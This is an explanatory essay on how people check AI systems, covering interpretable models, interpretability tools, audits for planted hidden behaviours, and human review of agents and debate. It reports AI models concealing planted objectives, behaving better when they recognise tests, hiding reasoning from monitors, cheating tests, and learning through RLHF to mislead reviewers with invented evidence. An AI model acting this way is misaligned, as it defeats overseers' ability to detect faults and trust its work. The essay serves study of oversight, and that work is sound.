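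In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model on the same hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Given a random patient who died and a random one who survived, the neural network assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time. Logistic regression, a much simpler formula, did so 77% of the time. The researchers still decided not to use the network on patients. Another of their models was a list of readable rules, one of which said that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The network had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

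Measuring accuracy could not expose the problem, because intensive care had also saved the asthma patients in the test set. Correcting the network so that asthma raised the predicted risk would have lowered its measured accuracy.

In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that was about as accurate as the best opaque ones but that people could read. It calculates a patient's risk as a sum:

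log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of death. Each f is a curve that the computer fits to the data, and a few more terms cover pairs of inputs. Because the model only adds these terms, a doctor can see how it uses each input by looking at one graph. For example, suppose f₂ is −0.3 for patients with asthma and 0 for everyone else. Asthma then multiplies the predicted odds of death by e^−0.3, or about 0.74. A doctor who thinks this is wrong can change the −0.3 by hand without retraining the model.

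A tester needs to know some medicine to see the error. The graph contains nothing about intensive care, and a programmer looking at it might conclude that asthma drugs protect the lungs. Doctors recognised the error because they knew that pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma and that hospitals treat those patients first.

### Asking the model instead

A tester could have found the asthma effect without a readable model. She could have entered the same patient's data into the neural network twice, once with asthma and once without, and compared the two predictions. This black-box test would have worked however complicated the network was.

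Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, measured how much such queries can reveal. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about each patient, then made three faulty copies of each model. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients, some added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age or blood pressure, and some reversed the effect of one risk factor, as in the asthma case. For example, a factor that raised the log-odds by 0.5 in the original model lowered them by 0.5 in the faulty copy.

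OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited all 32 models three times each. It could run calculations and get a model's prediction for any patient it made up, but it could not see the weights. It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits of faulty models, and listed that fault first in 68 of those 69. The three misses were all on one model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A short program the researchers wrote found all 24 faults. But they wrote it knowing what kinds of fault to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to supply the medical knowledge itself.

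Access to the weights barely improved GPT-6 Astra's descriptions of two of the neural networks. The descriptions accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the networks' predictions when GPT-6 Astra could only ask for predictions, and 95.1% when it also had the weights. The test was fairly easy, because the faults were large and the instructions named all three kinds. Even so, the result suggests that a tester who knows the subject and can vary the inputs freely does not need to look inside a model with a couple of dozen meaningful inputs. The pneumonia case supports a different point, that average accuracy is not enough.

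### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should not use an opaque model for decisions such as bail or medical treatment if a readable one will do. She thinks explaining an opaque model afterwards is a poor substitute, because the explanation is in effect a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the explanation agreed with the original on every case, people could use it instead of the original. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong about one case in ten, and a user can't tell which.

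Rudin also denies that readable models are usually less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful columns such as age and blood pressure. One of her examples is a list of three short rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts have used.

The stroke models support her on this. Liu and Yang's original models included one of the same type as Caruana's, and it ranked patients correctly 79.4% of the time for both outcomes, compared with 79.1% and 78.9% for the neural networks. GPT-6 Astra's descriptions of the models also illustrate her complaint about explanations. They were very accurate on average, but the typical one had 128 terms, which a doctor could hardly take in at a glance.

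Her argument is weaker for models that take images or text as input. Nobody has built a readable model that comes close to the best opaque ones at writing software or translating, so anyone who refuses to use an opaque model for these tasks has to go without a model of that capability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a statement from Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, reports no sign that inherently readable designs will become cheap enough to use for the most capable systems.

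A readable model can also give false assurance, because its graphs display noise as neatly as real effects. GPT-6 Astra listed everything surprising it found in the eight original stroke models, a total of 601 relationships that were not established medicine. Liu and Yang checked them against patients who had joined the trial later. Only 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Even someone who reads a model correctly still has to find out whether what it contains is true of patients.

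### What the tools do

A language model accepts any text, so a tester can't vary its inputs one at a time as she could for a stroke patient. A fault might appear only when a user mentions a certain country, or only twenty steps into a task. Researchers in *interpretability*, who try to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it, therefore study its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A language model has dozens of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every word or part of a word. These lists are easy to record, but a person can't tell what they mean by looking at them.

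A *probe* is a small classifier trained on these lists. To detect reward hacking, for example, researchers can collect the activations from many runs in which the model cheated and many in which it did not. They then find weights w and a constant b for which the score w · h + b is high when the activations h come from a cheating run and low otherwise. The trained probe needs only one multiplication and addition per number, so a company can run it on everything the model does. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that such probes detect reward hacking as it happens. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

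Training a probe requires labelled examples, so somebody must already be able to recognise what the probe is meant to detect. A probe trained to detect cheating can also pick up something that accompanies cheating instead, such as the difficulty of the task.

*Sparse autoencoders* do not need labels. They rest on the idea that a model packs many more concepts into its activations than there are numbers in the list, so that each number takes part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called *features*, and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

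h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here the d's are the features, and training pushes most of the a's to zero while keeping the sum close to h. A researcher then reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and names the feature, for example "legal language" or "refusal". The sum never matches h exactly, and Google DeepMind sees no sign that this error will go away.

The dictionary may be less necessary than people assumed. A neuron, the basic unit of a network, adds one fixed list of numbers to the activations, multiplied by how strongly the neuron is active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out single neurons by the texts that activate them and by what they add. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Goodfire has also argued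 that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work suggested. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders can't tell whether such findings carry over to models whose designs companies keep secret.

Other tools turn activations into words. At its last layer, a language model converts its activations into a score for every possible next word. The *logit lens* applies that conversion at an earlier layer. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. If "Texas" scores highly at a middle layer and the model then outputs "Austin", it probably worked out the state first. The *J-lens* refines this method by estimating how small changes at a given layer affect what comes later, averaged over many places in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that some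 of those places contribute mostly noise. Their improved version groups the activations, largely discards the groups that give poor results, and filters out words that appear spuriously.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing a model's activations in whole sentences. The method trains two copies of the model, one to turn a list of activations into a description and the other to turn the description back into activations. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed list is close to the original, which is possible only if the description carries information about the original. Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model represented internally that it was being tested but did not write this in its output.

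The last tool, *steering*, changes the activations instead of reading them. Researchers run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as one that is obviously a test and one that looks like real use, and subtract one set of activations from the other to get a direction, v. They then add or subtract a multiple of v from the activations as the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. According to Google DeepMind, the model was recognising the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the direction in the model's activations that represents recognising a test, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases. The best direction came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Steering a model in this way can have side effects, so the 8% does not measure how the model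 behaves in real use. But it gave the testers good reason to doubt the earlier results, which more tests of the same kind could not have done.

### Searching for planted behaviours

To find out whether such tools help, someone has to try them on a model with a known fault. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this with an *auditing game*. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective and gave it to teams of researchers who did not know the objective and had different levels of access to the model. The organisers knew the objective, so they could check the teams' conclusions. But a game with one model can't establish which tools work best in general, because a tool may happen to suit that model.

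Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models for this purpose in *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess. One method used examples of good concealment, and the other also penalised examples of confession.

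The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now fairly old model. In each investigation, it could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
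| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply that the auditor began, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, and they worked because a second model wrote many varied prompts. White-box tools helped only with the easier models. Where researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and trained concealment in the simpler way, access to activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The rate stayed at about 34% where they had used demonstrations. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

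Some of this is due more to the auditor than to the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the agent's conclusions. The agent sometimes neglected the tool, mistook noise for signal, or failed to infer the right answer from the evidence. A person or a stronger model might do better with the same information. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that agents with their sentence-producing tool outperformed agents without it on an auditing benchmark, even with no access to the model's training data.

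No tool was best for every behaviour. The summaries lowered the agent's overall success rate, but with them it identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 with chat alone. For a planted concern about animal welfare, the summaries reduced the number of successful identifications from 60 to 37.

Black-box audits are worst at detecting behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), such audits missed a planted loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom it served. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes retraining a limited number of parameters on a small, fixed set of examples instead of searching for the right prompt. This can make a hidden behaviour appear without its usual trigger. Nobody has yet compared this method with the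 others. It requires access to the weights but no understanding of them, so testers have an option besides chatting with a model or explaining its mechanism.

### Less ambitious aims

For years, many interpretability researchers hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, much as a programmer might recover readable code from a compiled program. Success would fully support the strong claim, because someone who understood every part of a model could rule out faults as well as find them.

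Around 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from that aim over the previous year. It called progress across the field disappointing and decided to judge its methods by whether they solve measurable problems, such as finding a goal hidden in a model. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mainly by reducing their reconstruction error, and concluded that it had never known how useful a smaller error was. It had expected probes built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

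The team also described an obstacle called *self-repair*. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the behaviour doesn't change and the disabled part looks unimportant. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, described the most ambitious version of the project, full understanding, as "probably dead" in his interview with Robert Wiblin.

Some researchers think this is a mistake. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and worried that demanding results within ten years would steer people away from such discoveries. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers keep only the methods that beat black-box alternatives on some measure, they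 will end up selecting for performance on that measure rather than for understanding.

Steering was enough to cast doubt on Sonnet 4.5's perfect score, and Google DeepMind fairly uses that case to show how much people can do with a very incomplete understanding. But steering could not have shown that Sonnet 4.5 had no other hidden tendencies. Ruling out faults in general would take something much closer to the full understanding that the team no longer expects, so the critics are right that something is lost without it.

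Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigating why models misbehaved and detecting misbehaviour as it happens. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks.

One reason to look inside a model is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers have relied on it heavily, for example to learn why a model declined to attack somebody during a hacking exercise. This works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6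 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Lindsey's team works on the alternative to reading a model's reasoning, so it has some stake in this concern. Still, both companies were reporting an unwelcome fact about their own products. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) also reports research in which monitoring failed when the written reasoning was the main sign that something was wrong. If a model can do more of its work without writing it down, harmless written reasoning is weaker evidence that nothing harmful went on.

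### Checking the explanation

If a tester can't trust a model's output, she can use a tool that reads the model's activations and describes how it produced that output, but somebody has to verify the description too. If she checks the first tool with a second, somebody has to verify the second tool's output as well.

The objection is particularly strong for tools that produce sentences. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that such a tool can invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect, and that nobody can trace which part of the activations led to which part of the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The two copies could settle on a private code in which a sentence about the weather stood for suspicion of the user. The reconstruction would be excellent, but the description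 would mislead anyone who read it. The researchers therefore confirmed their findings about Opus 4.6 with independent methods.

A tester can check an explanation of a model's behavior without relying on a further explanation if it predicts something she can observe independently. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested an explanation this way using 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy dropped to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to features for detecting harm and for refusing, which together kept the model from attending to the correct option. If that was right, weakening the refusal should restore the correct answers. When they turned down a single refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%.

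Anyone can count correct answers without accepting any claim about features, so this is much better evidence than a plausible story. It shows that the feature matters for these questions, but not that "refusal" is a good name for it or that the same mechanism operates when somebody asks for an essay. The remaining 7% of wrong answers may also have another cause. Because of self-repair, an intervention that changes nothing is weak evidence that an explanation is false.

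Testers can also check how far to trust a tool by running it on models in which somebody has hidden a known fault and counting how often it leads to the right answer. As with mixing known mistakes into the work that a grader sees, the planted faults have to resemble the real ones. In AuditBench, the best tool's usefulness depended on how the faults were planted. With that tool, the agent found 86.6% of behaviours that researchers had planted with documents and hidden in the simpler way, but the tool gave only modest gains on behaviours planted through demonstrations. Real faults arise by accident during ordinary training, and nobody knows which kind of planted fault they resemble more.

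Models without a planted fault are also useful because they show how often a tool raises a false alarm. In Liu and Yang's study, GPT-6 Astra reported 1,089 problems that the researchers could check by querying the models, and 60% failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real features of the model that were too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find. On the eight models with no planted fault, GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits. Its top-listed problem passed the check in six of those audits, and in eleven the researchers could not find it at all.

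## How well people check work they could not do themselves

After the tests, proofs and audits, a person usually decides whether to accept a system's work, and many organisations treat this person as their main safeguard. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this person's job may be impossible if the system is better at the task.

### The impossible task

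Bainbridge wrote about factories and aircraft in which computers had taken over control and a human operator stayed to watch the computer and step in if something went wrong. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". If engineers can fully specify how to make a decision, she argued, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why anyone should trust the operator's judgement about which decisions to accept.

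Suppose, for illustration, that the computer is right about 95% of yes-or-no decisions, the operator is right about 80%, and they make their mistakes independently. The computer will be right and the operator wrong in 19% of cases (0.95 × 0.20), and the reverse will happen in 4% (0.05 × 0.80). When they disagree, the operator is almost five times as likely as the computer to be wrong. He would do best to accept every decision, which would make his checking pointless.

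Bainbridge's argument assumes that an operator can check a decision only by making it again. But a person can check a program's sudoku grid without being better at sudoku than the program, and a radiologist who pulls up an older scan may have evidence that an AI tool did not use. The argument is strongest for cases like REDMOD's flag, where a radiologist examines the same scan the model analyzed and can detect less in it.

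Bainbridge also argued that operators lose the skills they need. An experienced operator adjusts a plant's output smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct the mistake. An expert who has spent a few years only watching a computer run the plant may perform like a beginner, and will have to take over just when something unusual has happened. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

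Attention is another problem. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people start to miss things after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewing AI-written reports is a different task, but a reviewer's attention may lapse in the same way if the last two hundred reports were fine.

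Bainbridge suggested having operators run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on simulators. She saw an irony in that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. If operators must check the computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. Rudin makes a similar case for readable models.

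### What the law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the company that provides a system must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
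- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely

An overseer can meet this description without knowing how the system works inside or being able to do its task. The law requires more when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for police, border control, migration and asylum. Two people who find the same pair of faces hard to tell apart may make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

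These rules do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in an annex to the Act, including hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), notes that the technical standards were late and that compliance was a heavier burden than legislators expected. It also weakened a separate duty, so companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, only to take measures that support such knowledge.

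Regulators will find some of Article 14 hard to enforce. An inspector can press a stop button to see if it works, but she can't easily measure whether an overseer "remains aware" of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) cites effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing does not easily cover. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act's focus on providers neglects other causes of over-reliance, including the setting in which people use a system. For example, an employer who allows thirty seconds per case may cause more over-reliance than the software does. Even a reviewer who understands automation bias still needs some way to tell which outputs to distrust.

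In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They argue that this requires an overseer with both enough understanding to recognise when to step in and enough power to do so. An overseer with neither gives everyone else the illusion of control and takes the blame when things go wrong.

### Approving an output and understanding it

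The computer scientist Jérémie Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, objects that rules about "human oversight" often do not distinguish approving an output from understanding it. If a procedure only requires a person to click "approve" or "reject", someone who understands nothing can follow it perfectly. Coding agents, for example, often ask users to approve commands whose effects they cannot realistically assess in the time they have. Lumbroso objects to approval when nobody could find out the reasons even if they tried, but not to the click itself, since a person may click after reading and thinking about the reasons.

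Suppose two programmers have changed the same file, and an agent that combines their work reports that it kept the newer version. The supervisor can't tell from the wording whether this is an honest account or just a sentence that tends to win approval. If the agent adds that the older version still called a part of the program that no longer exists, the supervisor can check. That reason also implies that the agent should have kept the older version if that part still existed. Lumbroso wants every important choice to come with such a condition, because it gives a third party something to test, and a fabricated condition can fail the test.

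Lumbroso grades reasons by how much a reader can do with them: read them, challenge them because they include what would overturn them, or verify them. He had AI systems build a mobile application in a programming language he did not know, and tested whether people could carry out each activity he had specified. He could verify the reasons about the application's purpose, but could only read and challenge those about the code. This is one experienced person's account of his own project, and he presents it as an illustration. It doesn't show that someone else would have caught important faults, such as a security hole that ordinary use of the application would not reveal.

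### Reviewing the work of agents

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people catch the mistakes of an agent that uses a web browser for them. The researchers, from Microsoft and the University of Washington, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, displays its plan, a description of each action, and screenshots.

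In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

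Anyone could have looked up these prices, but people missed the errors because the record was long and tedious and they had other things to do. Checking work the reviewer could not do is probably even harder.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognized the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People also spent longest with the checklist.

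People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart makes this mistake easy because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong number off a page.

The third study compared the original display with a new one that linked the checklist to the full record and highlighted the relevant evidence. Each person judged four answers with each display, two right and two wrong. The counts below follow from the percentages and averages that the researchers published:

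| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display helped people catch errors faster but not catch more of them, and people were more confident when they missed one. The estimates are very uncertain because the study had only 12 people. The 95% interval for the effect on accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. The rise in confidence is still worrying, because reviewers who feel sure won't ask someone else, as they might if they felt unsure.

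The display may have caused some of this confidence. It put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was wrong, which made the agent's own record look independently checked. People also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

Professional programmers take similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (June 2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 13 of whom had programmed for at least seven years. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote anything, by restricting what it could do and planning the work with it. They also watched it run and reviewed the code afterwards, which they found hard. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

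Relying on tests is risky because an agent can pass them by cheating, though the habit is understandable in developers with several projects and little time. The researchers describe the aim as efficient oversight, not perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews are good evidence of what such developers do, but not of how well it works, because nobody counted how many faults got through.

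### When checking makes the result worse

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people whose AI assistant was usually but not always right. In one, some participants first had to consider the assistant's arguments for both possible answers. The researchers concluded that it is difficult to give such people useful help.

Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose a system answers questions with two options and is right with probability a. A reviewer rejects a share d of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones, and switches to the other option whenever she rejects. The final answers will be right with probability

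a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

This is higher than a only if d/f is greater than a/(1 − a). If the system is right 90% of the time, she has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If it is right 99% of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely.

With the original display, the people in Grunde-McLaughlin's third study rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers and 2 of 24 right ones. At those rates, a reviewer would improve the results of a system that was right less than about 87% of the time (13/15) and worsen those of a more accurate one. The threshold is imprecise because only two right answers were rejected. A reviewer who rejects an answer can also usually look again instead of switching blindly, and a missed error may do far more harm than a needless second look. Still, a reviewer who improves results now can worsen them once the system becomes more accurate.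 The researchers cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone.

### Training on a reviewer's approval

The reviewers in these studies judged systems that nobody had trained to persuade those particular reviewers. But many language models learn from people's approval, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, the model can learn to win approval without being correct, which is a form of reward hacking.

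*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people without anyone intending it. The researchers used two small models, now very old, on tasks with known answers. One model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge the answers, with access to the passage and three minutes per answer. They also hired 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an output came from before or after the training, and they earned a bonus for correct judgements.

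Training raised the share of outputs that reviewers approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the share that were right. Reviewers also became much worse at spotting errors. After one version of the training, the share of wrong answers about the passages that they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With a more general reward, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, and for wrong programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. After the first version, reviewers misjudged 58.5% of all the answers, which is worse than chance.

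The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the student programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so neither group was making less effort. Training had changed the outputs. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and it invented more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the first test a student wrote.

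Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train the model directly on human approval, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They had noticed that students wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The reward predicted the students' verdicts almost as well as one student's verdict predicted another's, though such a weak reward could invite cheating. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model got better at the task and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

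So a reviewer's past accuracy is a poor guide once developers have trained a system on her approval, or on the approval of people like her. She will not notice the change, because the system will seem to her to have improved. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect flawed programs with a probe on the programming model's activations, but it did little better than guessing. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

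### Why a source helps and a plausible account does not

Having an AI system explain its answers may not help people check them. In one of three studies of this that Lumbroso summarises, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. People and the system together did no better with explanations than without.

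Valerie Chen and colleagues (2023) found that people made better decisions when a system explained its output with examples, but not when it showed how much each input counted towards the result. With examples, people and the system together did better than either alone. A tool that values houses, for instance, could show that location counted for 40% of its estimate, which a buyer can't confirm or refute. If it instead listed three similar houses and their sale prices, she could see that one of them has a sea view and the one she is considering does not.

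In a study of language models by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), explanations again led people to rely more on both right and wrong answers. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or when the explanation contained an inconsistency they could notice.

The reason is that evidence helps a reviewer only if it turns up more often with right answers than with wrong ones. In odds, the rule is

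odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the answer is right ÷ chance of the evidence if it is wrong)

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1. If it produces a plausible explanation for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, a plausible explanation raises the odds to about 4.2 to 1, or 81%. The reviewer has learned almost nothing, even though the explanation may have made her feel much surer. Now suppose that she opens the cited source, and that it supports 90% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. If it supports the answer, the odds rise to 24 to 1, or 96%. If it does not, the chance that the answer is right falls to about 32%. (All these percentages are invented.)

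A fluent model can write a plausible explanation for almost any answer, right or wrong. It can't change what a tide table or a court judgment contains, so citing a source gives readers a limited way to check the answer, provided they look at it. Wen and colleagues' model put invented quotations in its arguments, and people who had the real passage in front of them still accepted its wrong answers because three minutes was not long enough to check everything. A link to the exact paragraph would probably have helped them more than a better argument.

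Sources are also more useful for checking what an answer contains than for finding what it leaves out. One participant in the study of Magentic-UI realised that he could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. Others wanted to know which websites the agent had not visited and what information it had looked for but not found. An agent could report both, but the reviewer would have to trust that report or repeat some of the search.

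### Critics and debate

If a reviewer can confirm a flaw once somebody points it out, another AI model, called a *critic*, could look for flaws in a proposed answer. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides which is right.

Suppose two AI systems debate whether a 200-page contract lets a supplier raise its prices, and the judge is the customer, who can't read the contract properly. The first system says it doesn't. The second can point her to clause 84, which permits increases, and the first may reply that clause 91 cancels it. She now has to read two clauses and decide how they fit together. The hope is that a false claim has a weak point, that an opponent as capable as the system making the claim will find it, and that the judge can settle that one point. If so, systems that learn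 to win debates will learn to argue for the truth.

Debate can fail in several ways. The weak point may be too technical for the judge to assess, even in isolation. A dishonest debater may make an argument so long and complicated that its opponent can detect that something is wrong but can't find the faulty step. And if judges make a predictable mistake, debaters can learn to exploit it, as Wen and colleagues' models did with their reviewers.

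Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the recent experiments described here, with 507 people, for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, some people instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the false statement half the time.

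| What people did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from reading a debate and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant, but the gain on related questions was not. Debate did help, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and it is too low for a safety check. The people who read debates also started below 50%, so some of them might have moved towards it on a second attempt anyway.

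Confidence was a more useful guide to accuracy here than in the study of Magentic-UI. Of the people who read debates, including those who later discussed them in groups, 61.3% were right after reading, compared with 75.0% of the most confident quarter or so. A company could accept the most confident judgements and send the rest to an expert. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

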